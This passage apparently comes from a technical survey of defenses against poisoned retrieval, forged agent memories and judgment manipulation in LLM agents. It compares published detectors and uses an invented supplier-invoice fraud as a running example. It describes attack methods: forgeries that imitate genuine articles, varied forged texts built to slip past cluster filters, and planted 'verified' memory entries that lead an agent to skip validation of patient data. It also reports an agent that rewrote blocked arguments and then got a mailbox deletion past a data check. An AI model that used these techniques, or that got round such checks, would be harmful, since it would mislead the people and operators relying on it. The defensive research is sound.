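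RobustRAG also needs many model calls and careful tuning. Bin Munir and colleagues built a simplified version that made 31 to 36 calls per question. In one setting, attacks on HotpotQA succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. With a lower threshold for keeping keywords, attacks succeeded 3% of the time and the system answered 67% of the questions correctly, though that test had only 30 questions.

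### RAGSentinel and its certificate

RAGSentinel looks for documents that affect a model differently from the rest. It uses an encoder separate from the model that answers the question, and works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the question alone and then with each document. The change in its internal state gives one vector per document.
2. Software keeps the dimensions that changed most, shortens unusually long vectors and subtracts the average of all the vectors. The subtraction is meant to remove the topic that the documents share and leave the differences between their answers.
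3. The software finds the geometric median *c* of the remaining vectors z₁, …, zₖ. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and a few extreme vectors move it much less than they would move an average.
4. Each document gets a score that combines its distance from *c* with its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

 dᵢ = (1 − λ)(1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + λ · average of (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)).

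The weight λ depends on which of the two distances varies more among the documents. The software drops documents whose scores exceed a cutoff, then passes on the lowest-scoring ones that remain, up to half of the number retrieved.

In one of Quan and colleagues' examples, a user asks at what age people can withdraw money from an IRA, an American retirement account. Most withdrawals before 59½ carry a penalty, but two of the ten retrieved texts had been planted to give the age as 45. They scored 1.84 and 2.44, above the cutoff of 1.11, so the software dropped them. The five texts it kept scored between 0.28 and 0.69. It also dropped two genuine texts, which scored 1.92 and 1.95 and listed questions about IRAs without answering them.

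Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted document if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted (at most four out of ten retrieved, for example), the honest documents lie close together, and the planted ones lie far from them.

The second condition is very demanding. The theorem requires the average of the honest vectors to have a length greater than

k / (k − 2k′) × Δ,

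where *k* is the number of retrieved documents, *k′* is the number planted and Δ is the largest distance between two honest vectors. Since the software has subtracted the overall average, the honest and planted vectors must balance around zero. For ten documents, it follows that the centre of the planted group must be at least 8 times as far from the centre of the honest group as the two most different honest documents are from each other. With one or four planted documents, it must be 12.5 times as far.

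Ordinary search results are rarely that uniform. The theorem's conditions imply that every planted document scores higher than every honest one, but in the IRA example an honest page scored 1.95 and a planted text scored 1.84. The filter still worked there, even though the certificate doesn't apply. The published formula can't give a score above 2, but the worked examples include scores as high as 3.96, so the software may compute something slightly different.

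The measured results show that attacks can succeed often even when the planted documents are in the minority. These are averages over the three question sets, with ten documents retrieved:

| Planted documents | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

With one planted document, the filter missed 5–10% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 1–6% of the honest ones. Attackers who knew the method and chose their text to evade it succeeded at most 11% of the time. RAGSentinel takes about a second per question, roughly a third as long as RobustRAG. Without an attack, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 2 points with Qwen-2.5-7B but by 15 with Llama-3.1-8B.

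### TRIS and its three filters

The defense that Bin Munir and colleagues built, TRIS, combines three filters:

- **Grouping.** A second embedding model turns the retrieved documents into vectors. Software sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- **Overlap.** Software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and drops documents that nearly repeat it, as PoisonedRAG texts usually do.
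- **Memory.** A language model compares each document with the answer it gives from memory and drops strong contradictions.

They retrieved 50 documents for each question, up to five of them planted, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer. With the first two filters, attack success fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Testing the filters separately on Natural Questions showed where the improvement came from:

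| Filters in use | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Grouping | 33% |
| Overlap | 4% |
| Memory | 68% |
| Grouping and overlap | 3% |
| All three | 9% |

The overlap filter provided most of the protection, although it doesn't check whether any claim is true. It caught almost nothing when the attacker reworded the question instead of repeating it, and attack success with grouping and overlap rose to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Adding the memory filter cut attack success to 15% on Natural Questions and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question to a system that otherwise needed about 0.35 seconds.

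TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five documents, and 85% to 93% of attacks succeeded. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few documents. Another likely cause is that the five planted texts filled all five places. TRIS passes on the unfiltered set if it rejects every document, so even perfect detection would have let the attack through.

### A detector that compares documents in pairs

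Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested a detector that includes explicit contradiction checks between documents. It looks for five signs of poisoning:

- suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- odd formatting or repetition
- a contradiction between the two halves of a document
- a contradiction between two documents
- an embedding far from those of the other documents

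The contradiction checks use a natural language inference model. Giri and colleagues found that this model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts. A check that compares whole documents can raise a false alarm whenever a search returns something off topic, which is a good reason to pair claims about the same fact before comparing them.

The system combines its results into a trust index,

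T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

and flags the answer if T falls below 0.5. F measures how well the documents support the model's answer, C how well they agree with each other, and P the estimated probability of poisoning. When P exceeds 0.7, the system reduces T by up to 40%, because otherwise even certain poisoning could lower it by only 0.25. The term F can work against detection, since an answer copied from a forged document has that document's full support.

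Giri and colleagues tested four kinds of alteration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on 40 secure-coding rules that they wrote from published guidance. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Alteration | TruthfulQA: caught | TruthfulQA: false alarms | Coding rules: caught | Coding rules: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
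| Added instruction | 15 of 15 | 1 of 85 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 68 |
| Added contradictory statement | 8 of 15 | 1 of 85 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 68 |
| Misleading qualifier | 3 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 68 |
| Changed name or number | 0 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 7 of 12 | 17 of 68 |

The detector caught every added instruction but, like ordinary filters, did much worse on false claims. The samples are small, and the results probably understate the detector's ability somewhat, because a forged document counted as missed even if the retriever never returned it.

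Giri and colleagues suggest that the detector caught more changed values in the coding rules because a changed value there conflicted with other rules. This is plausible, but only 7 of the 24 alarms in that test were correct. Some of the other 17 may have come from clean questions for which the system also retrieved an altered rule.

The checks took 14.7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, about 17 times as long as answering without them. Giri and colleagues expect a graphics processor to bring this below two seconds.

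### How many alarms are real?

In these experiments, between 10% and 15% of the tested documents or samples were forged. Forgeries are probably much rarer in most company collections, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. As an invented example, suppose a system checks 1,000 documents, of which 10 are forged. It catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the honest documents. That gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones:

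9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

Roughly one in seven flagged documents is forged, so a system that deletes every document it flags would remove 50 genuine documents along with 9 forged ones.

Applying measured error rates to the same invented collection gives similar or worse results:

| Detector | Forgeries caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | 15% |
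| RAGSentinel, Natural Questions | 9.5 of 10 | about 59 of 990 | 14% |
| Giri and colleagues, with Qwen 3.5 35B | 6 of 10 | about 268 of 990 | 2% |

The last row uses a test with Qwen in which the detector wrongly flagged 23 of 85 clean samples. Qwen's answers were long and cautious, which lowered their score for how well the documents supported them. With Llama and a mixture of all four alterations, the detector flagged none of the 85 clean samples. But a detector that wrongly flags 3.5% of clean samples on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of that size. If the detector had that false-alarm rate and caught 40% of forgeries, as it did in the Llama test, only about one in ten of its alarms in the invented collection would be for a forgery.

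A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged documents, about 8 forgeries and 2.5 honest documents remain, so 77% of the final alarms are real. This holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both compare Harrow Paper's email with the same outdated record, the second will repeat the first one's mistake.

### Forgeries that leave little or nothing to contradict

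On TruthfulQA, the changed names and numbers that Giri and colleagues' detector missed were single errors in otherwise faithful text. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a similar failure on a HotpotQA question. The planted passage imitated the style of the real Wikipedia article and differed only in the answer. It didn't repeat the question, its vector was among those of the genuine documents, and the false answer was plausible enough to pass the memory filter. They found that most of the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA used this kind of imitation.

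A changed value is easy to find when a signed record is available. If a forged copy of Harrow Paper's supplier record changes only the account number, ordinary code can compare that field with the signed record and find the difference immediately. In these failures, the detectors had no signed record, so they had to rely on a document looking unusual or conflicting with another retrieved document.

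If no trusted source covers a claim, an anchored check has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a company's new supplier, Harrow Paper, gives an account ending in 9032 in its first email. The company has no earlier record of the account, so the check finds no contradiction whether the number is true or false. Bin Munir and colleagues tested their memory filter on ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. It made no judgement on any of them, so it removed no honest documents but couldn't have caught a forgery either. The other two filters removed all 30 planted texts in that test, probably because those texts still had the usual PoisonedRAG form.

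An attacker can also mislead an agent without forging anything, by removing true information. Suppose Harrow Paper sends an invoice for £12,000 and later a notice that cancels it. If an intruder deletes the notice from the company's inbox, the agent sees a genuine invoice whose account number matches the record, and pays a bill that is no longer due. A contradiction check can't compare a missing document, so the company would need independent evidence that the notice was sent, such as a numbered list of notices on the supplier's portal.

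Planted documents can cause the same kind of omission by pushing genuine ones out of the search results. Bin Munir and colleagues measured how often relevant genuine passages appeared in the top five results. The attack cut that rate from an already low 18% to zero. The rate for the top 50 stayed at 68%, so the passages were still in the collection, but they would not have reached a model or a contradiction check that received only the top five.

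### False documents that support one another

A group of forged documents can look like corroboration. Filters that look for groups of near-identical texts can catch forgeries that share wording, as PoisonedRAG's tend to. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, tested forgeries that differed in style and in the reasons they gave for the same false answer. They also replaced one of the five texts supporting that answer with a passage that questioned the evidence for the true one.

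They planted five texts per question, retrieved five documents, and tested three open models. The table shows average attack success on HotpotQA for attackers without access to the retriever:

| Defense | PoisonedRAG | Varied forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG remove clusters of similar documents, so they missed many more forgeries when the wording varied. Chen and colleagues measured this in an ablation that averaged results from the two defenses. When they limited how much wording the forgeries shared, 90% of the retrieved forgeries passed the first filter, which both defenses use, compared with 43% without the limits. Attack success without a defense hardly changed, so the variety helped the forgeries evade the filter rather than persuade the model.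 On Natural Questions, the varied forgeries succeeded against the two defenses about 18% of the time, compared with 4% for PoisonedRAG.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which builds a graph of the contradictions between documents, did badly against both attacks, but the test was outside the conditions they were designed for. In a related run with the same retriever, 98.4% of the planted texts reached the top five on HotpotQA, so for most questions the model received no genuine documents, and comparing the retrieved documents could not have recovered the truth. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG probably did better because they could discard the retrieved text and let the model answer from memory.

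Chen and colleagues didn't test RAGSentinel or TRIS. RAGSentinel's certificate wouldn't apply, because the planted documents were in the majority. When planted documents are in the minority, variety among them might make RAGSentinel's task easier or harder, because RAGSentinel depends on how documents affect an encoder as well as on how closely they resemble each other.

An anchored check is much less vulnerable to multiple forged documents that agree with each other. If the agent may pay only the account in the signed record, five emails that all give 9032 have no more effect than one.

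### Contradictions planted to cause doubt

An attacker may want to discredit a true source instead of establishing a false claim. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replacing one supporting text with a passage that raised doubts increased average attack success by 6 to 7 percentage points. The passage described a limitation in the kind of evidence that might support the true answer, then reported a later check that favoured the false one. It never stated the true answer or directly called it false. A system that compares claims about the answer would find the conflict, but might not detect that the passage was also meant to weaken the evidence for the true answer.

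If a system lowers its trust in any source that others contradict, an attacker can discredit the signed record with forged documents that contradict it, as in the truth discovery example with two fraudulent pages.

An attacker can also disrupt payments by creating contradictions on purpose if the system stops whenever sources disagree. In another invented example, the attacker emails the company a false account number for each of its 200 suppliers. None of the emails redirects any money, but each contradicts a signed record. If the agent holds every affected payment for review and each review takes ten minutes, the staff have more than 33 hours of work and suppliers get paid late.

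The company could avoid this by letting the agent pay the account in the record even when an unsigned email contradicts it. An attacker then can't stop payments with unsigned emails, but neither can a genuine supplier that needs to stop a payment to its old account.

### When the trusted source is wrong

An anchored method can fail badly if an attacker changes the trusted source. Suppose an intruder in the finance department replaces 4417 with 9032 in Harrow Paper's record and signs the new version. The fraudulent email agrees with the altered record, so the check doesn't flag it. If Harrow Paper then sends an invoice with its real account number, the system flags that invoice as the likely forgery. An outdated record can also cause the system to flag a genuine invoice.

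A majority method might detect the altered record if the agent also retrieved several old invoices that gave 4417. But, like A-MemGuard, it would probably also reject a genuine change of bank. Old documents can therefore help detect a change, but they can't show whether it was legitimate.

### Which failures does each kind of method avoid?

The table compares the two kinds of method. It assumes that each compares the actual claims and doesn't only look for unusual wording.

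| Problem | Majority method | Anchored method |
|---|---|---|
| One false value in faithful text | Can catch it if enough honest documents give the true value | Can catch it if the trusted source gives the value |
| No trusted source covers the claim | Can still compare the other documents | Can't decide |
| Many varied forgeries | Fails if they outnumber the honest documents that answer the question | Unaffected by their number |
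| Trusted source altered | May catch it if other honest documents disagree | Accepts the forgery |
| Trusted source out of date | May correct it if enough newer documents agree | Rejects the true update |
| True statement left out | Misses it | Misses it unless the trusted source contains the statement |
| Contradictions planted to cause doubt | Can ignore them if they are few | Keeps the trusted value, unless it stops at every conflict |

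The experiments support the two columns unequally. RobustRAG and RAGSentinel are majority methods, and so is the grouping filter in TRIS. Giri and colleagues' detector compares the retrieved documents with each other and with the model's answer. None of these four systems compares claims with a source that the operator has designated as trusted. The memory filter in TRIS comes closest, but it relies on what the model remembers from training, which isn't an attested record. Giri and colleagues leave checks against an outside source, such as the public database Wikidata, for future work.

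The entries for anchored methods therefore rest mainly on reasoning. Measuring their error rates would require a collection with signed records, some out of date, and both forged and genuine updates. In the tests described here, every document that disagreed with the accepted answer was forged, so the tests can't show how often a check would reject a genuine notice that a supplier had changed banks.

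## How can trust labels and contradiction checks work together in one agent?

A contradiction check can find that the supplier record and the email give different account numbers for Harrow Paper, but not which number to believe. Trust labels show that the finance department signed the record and that little besides the email itself supports the number it gives.

Contradiction checks also help when the agent answers a question without taking an action that the label policies restrict. Suppose the user only asks which account Harrow Paper uses, then makes the payment by hand. The agent never calls the payment tool, so no policy stops it from answering "9032". Louck excludes such answers from the guarantee of the memory system described earlier, and reports that they often stayed biased under every defense tested. An agent with both methods could answer that the signed record gives 4417 and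 that an unverified email from this morning gives 9032.

### Why a verdict inherits taint

A check cannot make an email trusted by finding that it agrees with the record. The check reads both the record (T) and the email (U), so by the join rule its verdict has the label T ⊔ U = U.

This label reflects a real weakness, because the email's author can choose wording that produces the verdict they want. A fraudster might write, "Our usual account stays open, but please pay this invoice into our project account, ending 9032." The record and the email could both be true, so a correct check would find no contradiction. An agent that trusted the email for that reason would pay the fraudster.

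If a language model performs the check, the fraudster can also write text to influence the model. Louck tested attacks that put forged notes such as "[Bank-confirmed]" in the untrusted text. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defense and 13% of the time when a model screened the text for malicious content. None succeeded against a rule based on where the text came from.

Adjusting the screening model didn't solve the problem. In another test, the model scored memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked them. When the system allowed every legitimate action, 26% of the attacks succeeded. Reducing this to 4% meant blocking two thirds of the legitimate actions, and the system stopped every attack only when it blocked all actions.

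A memory from an untrusted source can lose the signs of its origin, for example when the agent summarises it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves a limit on how well any check that sees only text can distinguish such a memory from a legitimate one. In the extreme case, the two have the same words, so the check has to treat them alike.

### Checks that can only lower trust

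It follows that a check may lower trust, withhold an action or call a person, but agreement alone should not raise trust. Let P mean that the labels satisfy the policy, and C that the check found no contradiction. A system that follows this rule acts only if

P and C.

If an action must pass both the label check P and the contradiction check C, an attacker who completely controls C can block actions but can't get one approved that the labels forbid. If the condition were "P or C", that attacker could get any action approved. For the same reason, a yes/no verdict that is enough to hold a payment under FIDES shouldn't be enough to release one. When two documents conflict, the contradiction check should lower trust only in the less well-attested one, because otherwise forged emails could discredit the signed record.

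*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in PACT, a monitor that checks each argument of a tool call. PACT joins labels in the usual way, and only a certificate from a trusted procedure can raise trust, for a specific requirement and kind of argument. If the finance department phoned Harrow Paper and confirmed the new account number, a certificate could let the agent use 9032 as the payee's account without trusting the rest of the email.

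By contrast, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a defense for groups of agents in which agreement can raise trust. The defense treats new claims as untrusted until it confirms them against its record of earlier claims, then uses the confirmed claims to judge later ones. If that confirmation depends on text an attacker could have influenced, one false claim that passes can help others pass.

The rule barely limits the agent when the trusted record already contains the value it needs. If the email gives 4417, the agent can take 4417 from the record instead, so the payment is the same and the number has the label T. The main model must still decide to pay without reading the email, as in CaMeL or with FIDES's hidden variables. The record also has to contain the value. A supplier record doesn't include the amount of a particular invoice, so the amount has to come from the user or another trusted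 source, such as a signed purchase order.

Genuine changes need some way to become trusted. In Louck's design, either two independent sources must confirm the change, as described earlier, or the user must approve the exact action. When Louck removed this route to trust, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. To count as independent, sources must have separate cryptographic identities and administrators and must not draw on the same upstream data. The company's own register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify.

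In a small test, compromising one of the two sources gained the attacker nothing, but compromising both let 67% of attacks succeed. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream provider, the system counted them as one and blocked the attacks. Louck didn't measure how often companies have two such sources, which largely determines how many actions a person would have to confirm.

The main drawback of the rule is that attackers can force needless reviews by planting contradictions. Labels can limit this too, if the system bases its response to a contradiction on how well attested the conflicting document is.

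### The invoice under three designs

The user asks the agent to pay Harrow Paper £12,000, and the agent finds the signed record (4417) and the email (9032). Three designs would handle them differently:

- **Labels only.** The policy requires a trusted account number, so the agent takes it from the signed record. It doesn't compare the record with the email.
- **Contradiction check only.** The agent reads both documents and compares their claims. It holds the payment if they conflict and otherwise follows the most specific instructions it finds. It has no labels to show which document is better attested.
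- **Both.** The account number must come from the signed record. An isolated model extracts the number from the email, and ordinary code compares the two. If they differ and the email has no valid signature from Harrow Paper's domain, the agent pays 4417 and alerts the finance department. If the signature is valid, the agent holds the payment while the department phones Harrow Paper on the number on file.

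| Situation | Labels only | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email from a lookalike domain | Pays 4417, but raises no alert | Holds the payment | Pays 4417 and raises an alert |
| Forged email from Harrow Paper's hijacked mailbox | Pays 4417, but raises no alert | Holds the payment | Holds the payment, and the call exposes the fraud |
| Forged email from a lookalike domain about a "project account" | Pays 4417 | Finds no contradiction and pays 9032 | Pays 4417 |
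| Genuine, signed notice of a new account | Pays the old account | Holds the payment | Holds the payment, then pays 9032 after the call |
| New supplier with no record | Refuses to pay | Finds no contradiction and pays 9032 | Refuses to pay and asks the finance department |
| Intruder has changed the record to 9032 | Pays 9032 | Pays 9032 | Pays 9032 |

The combined design does best when the notice is genuine, because it can recognise a possible update without taking the number from the email. It also withstands the attack on 200 suppliers described earlier, since unsigned emails produce alerts but don't delay payments. An attacker would have to get into a supplier's mailbox to delay its payment. But if a genuine supplier's mail server doesn't sign its email, the payment will go to the old account. None of the designs detects the altered record, which would require another trusted source.

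These outcomes follow from the rules of the invented designs, not from an experiment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reports that existing systems do little to combine influence tracking, memory history and support for individual claims, and that no benchmark in its catalogue tests the complete chain.

Separate tests show that trust labels can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, recovered some of this loss across AgentDojo as a whole by checking each argument separately. With the three strongest models they tested, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38% to 46% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. PACT has to infer each argument's role and origin automatically, and on 20 real MCP tools it identified the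 role correctly 87% of the time and the origin 77% of the time.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

An attacker who can write an agent's trust labels can make planted text look like the agent's own work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called FARMA, which assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin.

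One target is an agent that must validate patient data before importing it into a clinical database. The attacker plants three entries, written in the style of the agent's decision log, which state that another system has already validated data from this source. The attacker then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as a growing history of successful imports, and labels every entry with the source "agent" and the trust level "verified". When real data arrives, the agent retrieves these entries and skips the validation.

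The team's defense, SENTINEL, combines source labels with checks of the content. It assigns each entry a taint value of 0 if its declared source is the agent or the system, 0.4 if it is a tool or other external source, and 1 if it is unknown. The forged entries therefore get 0. Simple filters also look for suspicious words. The last layer, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

- **Claimed role:** an entry declared as external presents itself as the agent's own reasoning.
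- **Claimed history:** an entry cites more earlier runs than the memory contains.
- **Stock phrases:** an entry contains many expressions such as "established pattern".
- **Implausible success:** an entry claims a perfect record over many runs.
- **Structure:** an entry opens in a way typical of the forgeries.

Each sign gets a score sᵢ from 0 to 1, and the guard rejects the entry if

F = 0.2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5.

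At least three signs must therefore be present. The table shows how often FARMA succeeded. The health-records result was the same with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two tests used only GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | No defense | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard looks for memories that differ from the rest, so it failed when most of the memories were forged. The FARMA attack was less effective in the question-answering and shopping tests, where the agent also had passages or product listings that could provide evidence against the forged history.

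SENTINEL rejected none of 326 ordinary entries. Removing the Reasoning Guard let the attack on health records succeed every time, while removing any other layer made no difference. The source labels contributed nothing here because SENTINEL relied on what the entries declared about themselves. If the memory software had recorded which plugin wrote each entry, it could have labelled the forged entries untrusted. That wouldn't stop an insider who could alter the software's records.

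The guard's checks can also inherit taint, because the claimed-history check compares each entry with a memory the attacker can write to. Each later FARMA entry cites exactly the number of forgeries already planted, so its claim would match the memory if those forgeries had been accepted. The check can catch the claim only if SENTINEL has rejected enough of the earlier entries.

Karamchandani and colleagues built their list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates. In a preliminary test, the guard did not significantly hinder an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased around them. The 0% result therefore shows that SENTINEL can recognise this version of the attack, but provides little evidence of how it handles forged reasoning in general.

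### AGATE: separate checks on approval and data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary code to decide whether each tool call may run. The system checks separately whether someone authorised the action and whether the data in the call may go to its destination. It takes approvals from a source that text in the agent's memory can't alter.

Authorisation can come from the operator's settings or from an approval event issued by the software that runs the agent. An approval applies only to one session and the exact arguments of the call, so approval to pay £12,000 into account 4417 wouldn't cover a payment into account 9032. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A separate ledger tracks requests so that a repeated request requires new approval.

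For the data check, AGATE records the paths and fingerprints of the text the agent reads, using both exact values and overlapping 12-character stretches. It then checks for matches in the parts of a tool call that would carry data out. AGATE can block a call because of a match, but it can't treat the absence of matches as permission, which follows the lower-only rule. It doesn't check whether claims contradict each other, so it doesn't address false answers.

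In one test, a planted memory stated that the user had permanently approved certain refunds. The approval ledger had no matching entry, so checking the memory against it is much like an anchored contradiction check. Because no tools had been approved in advance, AGATE recorded an authorisation denial for the refund tool. If the operator had approved the tool for general use, the authorisation check would have passed and only the data check could have intervened.

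The researchers ran 12 business scenarios with three settings. The table counts individual denials:

| Tools the operator approved in advance | Authorisation denials | Data denials |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those listed for each scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These figures show which check intervened, but not how many attacks AGATE prevented, because one scenario can produce several denials and some may be mistaken. The team also didn't measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could complete with no tools approved.

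In one failure, which involved permanently deleting a mailbox, AGATE's data check blocked the first attempt because its arguments matched untrusted text. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and AGATE allowed a later call to the simulated deletion tool. Text matching could fail the same way in the invoice case, since an agent might turn "nine zero three two" in an email into "9032" in a payment. A label attached to the value would survive this change if the system tracked it through the model.

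Legitimate work can also require copying. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios triggered a total of eight data denials. Zhang and colleagues attribute five to legitimate reuse of content and two to confusion between files with the same name. The eighth correctly applied the policy. An earlier change had removed four false denials by ignoring descriptions and justifications in tool calls. The remaining problem is harder because a match shows only that the agent copied something, and a policy still has to specify when copying is allowed.

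### Judgment manipulation

Judgment manipulation, such as the praise that sways an AI reviewer, needs neither an instruction nor a forbidden argument. Qu and colleagues define the property that a secure agent should have as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Here J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, and d is the untrusted material the agent has to assess. The symbol ⊕ means inserting δ, text that doesn't change the correct answer, so the agent should make the same decision with or without δ.

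An agent's judgment is difficult to protect from what it reads because the agent can't review a paper or compare products without reading text from the people who produced them. CaMeL can prevent that text from determining which tool the agent uses, but Qu and colleagues don't credit it with protecting the agent's judgment. They find no existing defense that guarantees this protection.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured the problem with agents choosing between two software packages. The publisher of one package added a false claim to the package's description, for example that the competing package was no longer under active development. The description contained no instruction. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 comparisons. When the agent had to call an installation tool, results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 chose the attacker's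 package in none of 72 comparisons, Claude Opus 5 in 43 and GPT-OSS-120B in 58.

Here, a label correctly shows that the text came from the publisher but doesn't stop the attack. The attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when the text had a valid signature, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. CaMeL's strict policy stopped the attacks by refusing every selection, including all 348 honest ones, while its more permissive policies stopped none of the attacks.

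A contradiction check would often have nothing to compare, because the packages' structured data didn't directly contradict the false claims. Even when the agent was told to choose by the latest publication date and the deprecation flag, the attack still succeeded 62.5% of the time. In some replies, the agent quoted the correct date and then followed the false claim.

Louck and colleagues instead check whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim, meaning authority over the claim's subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not announce that a competitor's package has been abandoned. A language model identifies the subject of each claim, and code compares that subject with the publisher's identity, so the system doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true.

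They also compared ways of handling suspect descriptions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Treatment | Attacks that succeeded | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the description to its publisher | 100% | 6.2% |
| Also warn that claims are unverified | 70.8% | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence as unverified | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Remove the suspect sentence | 0% | 2.6% |
| Remove the whole description | 0% | 21.0% |

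Telling the model who made the claim had no effect on the attack. Removing the sentence worked much better, which fits the rule that checks should be used to withhold text, not to endorse it. When the system removed a sentence only if the standing check had also flagged the description, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded on two models and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 51% of decisions before removal, and about 10% of those successful attacks still worked afterward.

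Standing doesn't prevent a publisher from lying about its own package. It also wouldn't stop a fraudster who had taken over Harrow Paper's mailbox, because Harrow Paper has standing to announce that its bank account has changed.
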